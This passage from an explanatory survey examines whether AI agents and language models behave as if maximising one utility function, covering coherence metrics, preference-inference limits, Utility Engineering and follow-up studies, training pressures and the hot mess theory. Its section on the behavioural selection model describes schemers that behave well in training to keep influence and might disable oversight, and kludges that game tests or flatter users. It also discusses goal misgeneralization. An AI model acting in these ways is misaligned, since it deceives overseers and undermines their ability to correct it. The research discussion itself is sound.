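A third approach compares two ways of generating policies. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, define the coherence of a policy π as

C(π) = P(π | chosen from the optimal policies for a random reward) / P(π | chosen at random).

If the ten-route delivery robot's random reward depends only on where the parcel ends up, "always deliver" and "always bring it back" each have a coherence of ½ ÷ (1/1,024) = 512, and the other 1,022 policies have a coherence of 0. If every history gets its own random reward, all 1,024 policies have a coherence of 1.

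Xu and colleagues introduce simplicity by making the rewards sparse. They assign random rewards to a random number of transitions between states and 0 to the rest. Calculating a particular policy's coherence this way is hard, so they train a classifier to tell optimised policies from random ones. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy was optimised, the policy's estimated coherence is p/(1 − p).

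The experiment used 10,000 generated environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay in its current state. The most useful clue to whether a policy had been optimised was how often it stayed in one state permanently. Optimised policies did this less and tended to pass through states with more exits, which fits the idea that they move towards a valuable state through states that leave many options available.

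Two other results are less encouraging for the simplicity proposal. When the environments had random transitions and little structure, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all the possibilities. Across 10,000 random rewards, the most common optimal policy came up no more than three times, and making the rewards sparser didn't change this. In the structured environments, the classifier couldn't tell policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for dense ones, possibly because even in the sparse case half of all transitions had a reward on average. The experiments show that optimising for a reward can leave recognisable traces in a policy, but not that the simplicity of the reward adds anything.

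A follow-up, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, used a game in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place. The researchers trained 50 policies on rewards given only at the end of a run and 50 on random rewards for every transition, then trained classifiers to distinguish them. The classifiers' ratings of other policies matched the researchers' expectations, including for good taxi policies spoiled by changing 70 to 80 actions. But the coherence ratings of ordinary taxi agents started to fall after about 10,000 rounds of training. The post attributes this to the classifier, which had learned from policies trained for only 1,000 rounds. That is plausible, but it makes the measure unreliable for the highly trained systems the proposal is about.

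The post's best classifier also needs a map of all the states, which isn't feasible for a language model because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Researchers can instead specify the goal in advance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to infer a model's capabilities, then measures how fully the model uses them on a larger task. If a model can take many measurements and average them but takes only one, its poor answer is evidence of low goal-directedness rather than low ability. This method avoids having to find a suitable utility function, but it tests only whether the model pursues the goal it was given, so a model with a different simple goal could get a low score.

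### Splitting a policy into goals and planning

Even if we find a short description that fits an agent perfectly, we may not know what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer trying to work out people's preferences without assuming they are rational. They split a person's policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes.

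Many different pairs produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three that they call degenerate:

- The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The reward is 1 for every action in π and 0 for every other action, and the planner takes whichever action pays most immediately.
- The reward is −1 for every action in π and 0 for every other action, and the planner takes whichever action pays least.

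The proof shows that choosing the simplest pair won't exclude the degenerate pairs. In the simplest pair that produces π, applying the planner to the reward gives π, and a few short instructions then turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. So each degenerate pair is longer than the simplest pair by at most the length of those instructions. Reversing both parts of a sensible pair, for example by flipping the signs of β and every utility in Boltzmann rationality, also leaves the policy unchanged and adds only a few bits.

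On the grid, the sensible description of an agent that goes to square 37 takes 127 bits, with 120 for the planner and 7 for the goal. Describing it as a planner that goes to square 37 regardless of its reward, paired with a reward of 0, takes about as many bits. So does describing it as a planner that minimises its reward, paired with a reward that is lowest at square 37.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for people, the sensible pair is much more complicated than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify exactly how biased people are, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it, and it doesn't apply to the agent on the grid, which makes no mistakes. For an agent like that, simplicity doesn't decide between the descriptions, but for people it may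 favour the wrong one. Penalising descriptions that take longer to run doesn't solve the problem.

### Prediction without attribution

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. All the pairs produce that policy, so choosing the wrong one doesn't make her predictions any worse. If she knows only part of the policy, she can still prefer complete policies with short descriptions. "Go to square 37" is a short policy whether she says that the agent wants to be there or that it wants to be elsewhere and plans backwards. The simplicity proposal can therefore still stand as a claim about behaviour, but the theorem shows that behaviour and simplicity alone are not enough to infer the agent's goals.

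Some predictions require separating an agent's goal from its planning. Suppose an agent usually reaches square 37 but occasionally takes a wrong turn, and more training will improve its planning without changing its goal. If it wants to reach the square, it will get there more reliably. If it wants to avoid the square and has been planning backwards, it will start to stay away. Both descriptions fit everything the agent would do before this training, so observing the current policy for longer can't distinguish them. The same problem arises if we want to help the agent, since a machine that misidentified a person's goal and planning might predict her behaviour perfectly and still try to give her the opposite of what she wants.

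Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make one such assumption when they require that β is never negative. Few people would believe that an agent favours the actions that serve its goal worst, so a modest assumption may be enough for simple cases. It is harder to find an assumption that distinguishes an unusual goal from a systematic mistake.

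An observer could also look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards. But he has been betting confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Her choice fits both explanations, but her decision procedure would distinguish them. In the first case she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, and in the second she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are bad.

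This works only if we know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob. A neural network has no such labels, so researchers have to work out what its internal activity represents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines this probing with behavioural tests, in which researchers alter the agent's environment or give it tasks with several goals. If a network represented square 37 and used that representation to choose its route, we would have a reason to reject the planner that ignores its goal. We would still need to find out whether the network treats the square as something to reach or avoid.

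### Simple in which language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for finding routes might need only 10 bits for the planner on the grid, while a more primitive one might need 300. In the second language, the 200-bit table is shorter than the planner, so the goal no longer gives the better description. Someone could design a language in which the code for one particular random table is "0". Description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. The constant matters less when there is more behaviour to explain. On the grid with a million squares, even a 300-bit planner is far shorter than a table of two million bits.

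Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on using a "reasonable" language, in which the instructions for building degenerate pairs are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

The choice of language also affects which agents look simple. "Never lie" is a short rule about actions, but a utility function over states of the world would need a much longer description to produce the same behaviour, because it would have to distinguish results achieved by lying from the same results achieved honestly. An agent that follows moral rules may therefore seem much more complicated in a language designed for describing outcomes than in one designed for describing conduct.

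For a learned agent, the most relevant language for measuring simplicity may be the one implicit in its training. Xu and colleagues suggest that we could count a reward function as simple if a neural network learns it easily. This would make the claim testable, provided that researchers measured ease of learning before observing the finished system's behaviour. They could train networks on many candidate goals and record how many examples the networks needed to learn each one. They could then train a new network on a task where two of those goals require the same behaviour, and predict that it will follow the easier one in situations where the goals require different behaviour.

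## Whether one utility function fits a language model's choices

If a single utility function describes a language model, a fairly short list of numbers should predict many of its choices. Budget tests check whether purchases fit a single utility function. But a language model will also compare very different things, such as a kayak and a fall in global poverty, so there are many more ways for its choices to be inconsistent.

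A utility function fitted to a model's choices can be tested in three ways, and a model may pass an easier test but fail a harder one. The easiest test is whether the function predicts the model's other answers to the same kind of question. A harder one is whether it agrees with answers to a different kind of question, such as naming a price instead of picking an option. The hardest is whether it predicts what the model does when the model's own work affects which outcome occurs. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on the hardest test, because they concern what systems will do to get the outcomes they rank highly.

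### Questions about five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to fit one utility function to a language model's choices, in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 18 open models and five proprietary ones two descriptions at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

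A model's answers to the same question can vary, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a fixed number. The curve has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the model should pick x over y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 0.6, a mug has a mean of −0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1/√1 = 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should pick the kayak 84 per cent of the time. This is called a random utility model.

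Mazeika and colleagues fitted a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, 1,000 numbers in all, using choices on 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. They began with random pairs and then concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in value or that they had rarely asked about. They tested the result on random pairs they had left out of the fit.

The fitted utilities correctly predicted GPT-4o's favoured option in 92.0 per cent of these new pairs. Utilities fitted to a program that answered at random were right 50.3 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was also decisive, choosing its favoured option 90.3 per cent of the time on average. The random program scored 58.7 per cent on this measure, because 20 random answers rarely split evenly between two options.

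This supports the claim that GPT-4o's answers fit one utility function. The function has far fewer numbers than there are pairs, and it predicts answers that weren't used to construct it, which Shah's construction can't do.

### Cycles, lotteries and capability

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles among randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of these sets contained a cycle. If a model decided each pair by a coin toss, a quarter of the sets would contain one.

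They treat decisiveness as a sign of Completeness, but an agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes also satisfies the axiom. And, as in the portfolio tests, a model has to pick a letter even if it can't compare the options.

The test of lotteries is more informative. The researchers fitted a utility to each gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as they did for any other option, and compared it with the average utility of the gamble's prizes. The fitting procedure doesn't force the two to agree, because the scale comes from how reliably the model picks one option over another. The difference was smaller in more capable models, even when they had to work out the probabilities, as with an upcoming election. But a small average error doesn't establish Independence, because a model violates that axiom if mixing the same third outcome into both options reverses even one of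 its preferences.

Both results are part of a trend with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Models with higher scores tended to have more accurate fitted utilities (a correlation of 0.76) and smaller errors on lotteries (−0.87). Mazeika and colleagues describe this as coherence emerging with scale, though their graphs use exam scores rather than model size, and the models also differed in their training.

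They also looked for utilities inside three Llama models using a linear probe, which is a simple formula trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probe did little better than chance in the smallest model, which has about a billion parameters, but in the largest, which has 70 billion, it predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities. This makes it more plausible that the model uses utilities to choose, but a probe can find information that the network doesn't use.

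The good fit has a less ambitious explanation. Any process that scores each description and picks the one with the higher score will produce transitive choices, whatever the score measures. A model might be scoring how good each piece of news sounds. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that the value of news depends on what the model already believes. A model that already thinks cancer has been cured may give a low utility to learning that it has.

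They did try to connect the utilities to less restricted behaviour by asking questions that a model could answer freely, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than another choice between "A" and "B", but the models still only said what they would do.

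### Order, wording and the missing neutral answer

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the option labels, and put the questions after a long programming task. The new utilities correlated strongly with the originals each time.

More troublingly, changing the order of the options could change a model's choice. When GPT-4o lacked a firm preference, it often answered "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when offered a car or $3,000, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models repeat a letter to express indifference when the question doesn't allow them to say so. In support,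 they show that averaging the two orders makes the fitted utilities more accurate across many models.

This evidence is weaker than they suggest. A bias towards "A" would also cancel out when they averaged the two orders, so the fit would improve whether or not the model was indifferent. Suppose GPT-4o still always answered "A" when the sum rose to $3,100. If it prefers more money to less, it can't be indifferent between the options at both sums. Either the bias outweighs small differences, or the model has incomplete preferences, like the woman thinking of emigrating. Researchers could investigate this with the design of *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which compares graded versions of one option with a fixed alternative, with and without reasoning.

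The most controversial results concern human lives. To find how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to a life in another, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X,

where N is the number of lives. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny such a preference if asked directly.

The formula can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose two countries have the same slope a and their values of b differ by 0.23. If a is 0.1, the exchange rate is e^(0.23/0.1), or about 10 to 1. But if the two variances add to 1, the model would pick the favoured country only about 59 per cent of the time when the numbers of lives were equal. The rate is high because a is small, which means the model barely responds to the number of lives. A reader might reasonably see this as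 insensitivity to the number of lives more than contempt for Americans.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) criticises the use of forced choices. When researchers let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, it valued lives in all the countries equally. When they replaced the neutral option with a four-point scale that required it to lean one way, it again valued lives in some countries more than others. Neither version is obviously correct. Training might have taught the model to give neutral answers about nationality, while a forced choice may magnify a lean that would never affect anything else it did. But because GPT-4o showed a preference only when it had to lean one way, we can't treat the forced answers as a simple report of its values.

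*Mind the Gap* (2026) measured the stated preferences of 24 models, allowing "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as extra answers. Depending on the model, between 48.2 and 100 per cent of answers were neutral. "Equal Preference" is compatible with any utility function that gives both options the same value. "Depends" could mean that the model has no ranking, or that the question left out something relevant. The paper excluded both answers from its rankings because including them would have produced too many ties. This is reasonable for comparing rankings, but not for testing whether a complete ranking exists.

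### Moral choices and the effect of averaging

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over order before fitting, so their results depend on whether averaging is harmless. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested transitivity without averaging in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They used sets of seven short descriptions of wrongs, one for each of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. The model had to say which wrong was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs in a set.

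The researchers gave six such sets, each in two orders, to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and a version of Grok 4.1. This produced 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 sets of choices. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers read the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated samples.

A set meets the weakest condition if the seven wrongs can be ranked so that the model follows the ranking on every pair with a probability of at least one half. Of the 60 sets, 36 met this condition, and only eight met a stricter one that raises the probability to at least nine tenths.

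Wasson and colleagues also considered whether a model might draw its ranking at random from several, each of which is transitive. For any three wrongs, the probabilities would then have to satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

Suppose a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, but judges x worse than z only half the time. Its choices meet the weakest condition, but no mixture of rankings can explain them, because any ranking that has x worse than y and y worse than z also has x worse than z. A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of the 60 sets.

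Only 7! = 5,040 of the 2²¹ possible patterns of choices fit a ranking, so if a coin toss had settled each choice, about one set in 416 would have passed. The result of 36 out of 60 therefore shows a good deal of structure in the models' choices, but they still break the condition often enough to refute the claim that a ranking fits every set.

The random utility model used by Mazeika and colleagues is one kind of mixture of rankings, so at least 47 of the 60 sets can't fit it exactly. It can still score high on accuracy, because that score counts only which option a language model favours, not whether the probabilities are right.

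The rankings were also unstable. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. Grok, for example, ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all six sets and both orders, four of the five models produced a transitive ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. A small invented example shows how averaging can create a ranking that was never there:

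| Judgement | Probability in one order | Probability in the other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury is worse than betrayal | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Betrayal is worse than sacrilege | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Injury is worse than sacrilege | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first order, injury is worse than betrayal, betrayal is worse than sacrilege, and sacrilege is worse than injury. In the second order, all three comparisons are reversed. Both sets of comparisons are circular, but the averages rank injury as worst, then betrayal, then sacrilege.

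The low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* may still be real. Its 500 outcomes differ much more in value than seven wrongs of similar severity, so a bias towards one position should change fewer of the choices. But like the portfolio scores, the published rate is calculated after averaging out the effect of order.

### The axioms with and without reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers may be more consistent than one that answers at once. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared the two on questions testing the axioms of Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and Independence. They scored each model by the proportion of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models that reasoned first scored higher in every model family and at every size tested. The researchers concluded that models that don't reason often fail even basic requirements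 of rationality.

They then studied one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail by having it choose between a sure sum S and a probability p of winning a larger sum G. The model nearly always gambled when p·G was more than S and took the sure sum when it was less. For example, it would nearly always choose a 10 per cent chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average, over a guaranteed $5. The estimated utility function was close to u(x) = x, so each extra dollar added about as much utility as the last.

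Such consistency may come from arithmetic. A model that has learned to calculate expected value will obey the axioms whenever the outcomes are sums of money, as a person with a calculator can. On the causal reading, this is expected utility maximisation, at least for these questions. But it is much weaker evidence about whether the model consistently ranks outcomes that have no numerical value given.

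Some deviations remained even with reasoning. The models strongly preferred a known even chance of winning to an unknown one. A single choice of this kind could reflect a belief that the unknown chance is below one half. But suppose an urn holds only red and black balls, in unknown proportions, and a model prefers the known chance both when red wins and when black wins. It would have to think that red and black each have a probability below one half, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to one.

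Tak and colleagues also tried to change the models' emotional state, either by describing an emotion in the prompt or by directly altering the network's internal activity. Both methods slightly reduced compliance with the axioms. The prompts also changed the models' preferences, sometimes so drastically that models told to feel even mild fear never gambled.

For Qwen3-4B, Tak and colleagues described the change with the utility function u(x) = x^ρ, where ρ is close to 1 normally and lower under fear. If ρ were 0.5, a sure $5 would be worth 2.24 and a 10 per cent chance of $100 would be worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the model would take the $5. Each emotional state might then have its own utility function. But a claim that allows a new function for every prompt would be like Simon's equation with a new k for every observation.

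Mazeika and colleagues produced a larger change by telling a model to answer as particular politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The same network can therefore produce choices that fit very different utility functions. Anyone who claims that one function fits "the model" has to specify which role the model is playing, usually the default assistant.

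### Prices that don't add up

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models' judgments about the preferences of a person described in the prompt agree across formats. Some software asks a language model what a user would pay for various things, turns the answers into a utility function, and uses that function to choose for the user. This makes sense only if the answers to different questions are consistent with each other.

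They gave six models descriptions of flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and asked two kinds of question. For the first, a model had to state the most the user would pay for an item. For the second, it saw two offers, each an item with a price, and had to state how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. They assumed that an offer's utility is the item's dollar value minus its price, but put no other restriction on the items' values.

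Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $400 for a morning flight and $300 for an evening one. The morning flight costs $350 and the evening one $280, so the morning offer is worth 400 − 350 = $50 to the user and the evening offer 300 − 280 = $20. The evening flight would therefore have to become $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model instead estimates the required price cut at $80, its answers are inconsistent by $50.

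No pair of values for the flights fits all three answers. The best compromise is about $417 for the morning flight and $283 for the evening flight, which is off by about $17 on each answer. Ford and colleagues measured inconsistency by the typical size of such errors. They first averaged repeated answers to the same question so that random variation wouldn't count as inconsistency.

They also compared each direct estimate of the difference between two offers with the sum of the estimates through an intermediate offer. If a model rates the second offer $10 better than the first, and the third $10 better than the second, it should rate the third $20 better than the first. If it rates the third only $5 better, no set of dollar values fits all three answers, but a test of transitivity would miss this because the ranking is still consistent.

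Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies, especially between the two formats, and these persisted when they repeated the questions. They conclude that one utility function can't faithfully summarise the answers. However, they tested only functions in which every dollar counts equally. Someone with little money might care more about each remaining dollar after an expensive purchase, so her answers could fail the test even if they were consistent. This seems unlikely to explain all the inconsistencies, since the comparisons often involve moderate differences in price.

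Uncertainty about the user doesn't explain the conflicting answers well either. Suppose the model treats two kinds of user as equally likely, one who values the morning flight at $100 more than the evening one and another who values it at $200 more. If the model averages over the two every time, both formats should imply a difference of $150. But the results don't show that the model's own preferences are inconsistent, because the conflict may lie only in its predictions of what the user prefers.

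*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) sets up a comparison of this kind for the models' own choices. It uses ten economic choice tasks and a set of strategic interactions, and evaluates the outcomes of both with the same utility function. It also allows for occasional random answers, so that a few slips don't count as a new preference.

A function might fit well in one format and fail in another for several reasons. Picking a letter requires only a comparison, while naming a price requires a number, and a network may have learned different ways to produce the two. Pairs left out of a fit also share their wording and outcomes with the pairs included in it, so any habit that affects both will help the predictions. For example, if a model responds to how pleasant a description sounds, a function fitted to some pairs will predict the rest,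 but it may fail when the question asks for a price, because pleasant descriptions don't have obvious dollar values.

### When something depends on the result

The hardest test is whether a model will work harder for an outcome that it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted a random utility model to the stated preferences of seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They fitted each language model separately for four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted new choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 fits was 0.889.

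Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that the work was an entry in a competition and that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the entry won. In one version, this outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Everything else was identical. Three language models then judged which piece of writing was better, without knowing which outcome each prompt had named.

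If the fitted utilities motivated the models, the writing for the preferred outcome should have won more often. Across 8,400 comparisons, it won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 model–task combinations showed a reliable benefit.

This could have happened because the models were already writing as well as they could, or because the judges couldn't detect improvements. So Zhou and Ackerman also compared prompts with and without an explicit appeal to do well. Writing produced with the appeal won 76.8 per cent of the time, and the effect was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the win rate to 61.2 per cent.

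One objection is that a utility maximiser might try equally hard for both outcomes. Saving people of a low-ranked nationality is still good, and if effort has no downside for a model, it has no reason to do less than its best for either group. But if the models were already doing their best, the appeal to do well shouldn't have helped so much, unless they learned from it what the judges wanted. That is possible, since the appeal also made the writing longer, by about 66 words in the reports on technical failures.

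Another objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman partly answer this too. When the prize was something harmful, the writing won only 40.5 per cent of the time against writing with no sponsor or prize, even after they had removed refusals. So the models responded to some of the consequences described in the prompt. But developers had probably trained models to avoid the harmful outcomes Zhou and Ackerman chose, and a model could have learned to do worse work whenever a prompt mentions such outcomes, without weighing how bad they are.

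A defender of utility theory could add a preference for good writing to the models' utility functions, but this wouldn't rescue the original prediction that the models' rankings of lives and policies would affect what they did. Zhou and Ackerman tested only one way this could happen, and a small effect is still possible. The preferences may also affect other decisions, such as which action a model recommends. Zhou and Ackerman cite work from the same year by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

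## Whether training and scale make systems more coherent

The selection argument assumes that training penalises inconsistent choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher exam scores also had more consistent stated preferences, but that trend doesn't show what caused the consistency. Training could have caused it only if inconsistent models scored worse during training.

### What training penalises

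Developers usually carry out reinforcement learning on language models with policy-gradient methods. As *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains, this amounts to maximising the expected reward

J = E[ r(x, y) ],

where x is a prompt from the training distribution, y is the model's answer and r is the reward. Whether it comes from a model of human judgements or from an automatic check, it is a reward for one answer to one prompt. Nothing in the formula compares the answers to two different prompts, so an inconsistency costs the model something only if one of its answers earns less than another answer would have.

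Suppose we train an agent to choose between two fruits, with a reward of 3 for an apple, 2 for a banana and 1 for a cherry. Half of the training offers are an apple or a banana, and the other half are a banana or a cherry. Let p be the probability that the agent takes an apple over a banana, q that it takes a banana over a cherry, and c that it takes a cherry over an apple. Its average reward is

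J = ½·[3p + 2(1 − p)] + ½·[2q + (1 − q)] = 1.5 + p/2 + q/2.

The maximum is 2.5, reached when p and q are both 1. c makes no difference, because the agent never had to choose between a cherry and an apple. If it started out preferring the cherry, it can finish training with a perfect score and still have circular preferences.

If one offer in a thousand were a choice between a cherry and an apple, always taking the cherry would lower the average reward by 0.002. Training would then discourage the circular preferences, but with about 1/250 of the pressure it puts on each of the other two choices. Grace notes that the force of such a pressure also depends on how hard the behaviour is to change. A change to the network that fixed this choice might spoil others that come up more often.

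Training can even reward circular preferences. Suppose human raters compare fruits two at a time. They favour the apple over the banana because it keeps longer, the banana over the cherry because it is more filling, and the cherry over the apple because it is sweeter. An agent that copies all three judgements gets the most reward, and any agent that ranks the fruits in a single order gets less.

The example treats p, q and c as separate settings, but a real network makes all its choices with the same parameters, so training on two of the pairs also affects the third. If the network learned to score each fruit and choose the one with the higher score, it would choose the apple over the cherry without having been trained on that pair.

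### Choices that never came up in training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents generalise in this way. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other move. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then retrained copies of each agent on every red or black object, for a total of 108 agents. Each maze contained only one object, so the agents had never had to choose between two.

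They then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 276 pairs were drawn from 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that never appeared in training. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, using the same formula as Boltzmann rationality. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of pairs left out of the fit.

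This is good evidence that trained agents can be consistent about things they were never graded on in training. But it doesn't show that selection removed inconsistencies, because no training maze could have penalised a circular choice. A simpler explanation is that the agents head for whatever looks most like an object they have learned to find. Some objects look more like it than others, which is enough to rank them. In line with this, the agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour.

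Agents that Brown and Young had retrained on a second object still valued features of the first one. If the two objects had a feature in common, the agents valued that feature more and the new feature less, so reversing the order of training could change their final preferences considerably. Someone who knew only an agent's latest reward would therefore mispredict some of its choices, even though those choices mostly fit a ranking. Brown and Young predicted the agents' preferences well from each agent's whole training history, by simulating how a small set of internal values would change as the agent learned to earn reward.

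Researchers had already found that agents can competently pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traced this to features of the environment that correlate with reward during training but not afterwards. In one example, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also discusses, an agent collected many keys, although most were no longer useful for opening boxes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must have been capable of achieving the intended goal, which excludes failures caused by incompetence.

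Collecting keys is a consistent aim, so these failures don't contradict utility maximisation. They show that a system can coherently pursue something other than its reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also warns that greater ability could make such failures worse, because a system that plans with a mistaken idea of what is valuable will pursue the wrong goal more competently as its model of the world improves.

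A language-model agent showed a weaker version of the same problem in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached its goal every time a locked door blocked its path, but the key still influenced what it did after the researchers removed the door and the key became useless. They conjecture that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its prompt. A utility function that gives keys a small value might explain this, so the behaviour needn't be incoherent.

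### Which motivations training favours

The behavioural selection model, which appeared on the Alignment Forum in December 2025, is a method for predicting the motivations of trained systems. It starts from the "cognitive patterns" inside a system that drive its behaviour. For each pattern, we work out what actions it would cause during training, and whether those actions would lead the training process to keep it. The patterns that do most to preserve themselves are the likeliest to influence the system once people are using it. In a follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the model's author describes three kinds of pattern that should do well:

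- *Fitness-seekers* want reward or continued influence for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want power in the long run, and behave well in training so that they will still have influence afterwards.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that happened to score well, such as writing code that passes only the specific tests, or flattering the user.

If only one way of behaving scores highest, all three behave that way in training, so the score gives no reason to favour a system with a single overall goal over a kludge. This is a problem for the selection argument, because the parts of a kludge may conflict in situations that training didn't cover. For example, if flattering users never conflicted with passing tests during training, the system may have no settled way to weigh the two aims when a user is proud of code that fails.

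The three kinds of system could behave very differently after training. A schemer might try to disable human oversight, and a competent reward-seeker would look for creative new ways to get reward. The author thinks a kludge is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. People who see a system cheat on its tests therefore need to know why it cheated, which the cheating alone doesn't show.

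The author also says that the model leaves out AI systems' reflection on their own aims, and that this reflection might turn out to be the main influence on their motivations. If so, the most important pressure towards coherence may be the one Grace worked out in detail, in which an agent notices conflicts among its own preferences and resolves them.

Anthropic's *persona selection model* is a different account of what training selects. On this view, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. The model's choices would then be about as consistent as the character's. Anthropic leaves open whether later training also gives the model goals of its own, and expects that longer training might make future systems less like characters.

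### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

The follow-up on behavioural selection also remarks that current systems tend to break down in very long contexts, where errors often accumulate instead of being corrected. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had proposed the more general "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. In an accompanying survey, four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions, five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence. The survey explained coherence partly as how well a single fixed utility function would account for something's behaviour. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey recorded the impressions of only eleven raters and is now mainly of historical interest.

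Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with measurements. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as the total variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time and 1 if its errors come entirely from variation between runs.

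They tested models on scientific questions, general knowledge, 500 software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The models, all released in 2025, included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They asked the frontier models for a probability for each answer, so that the models could indicate uncertainty instead of guessing. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 kept switching between two answers to a question about being disconnected.

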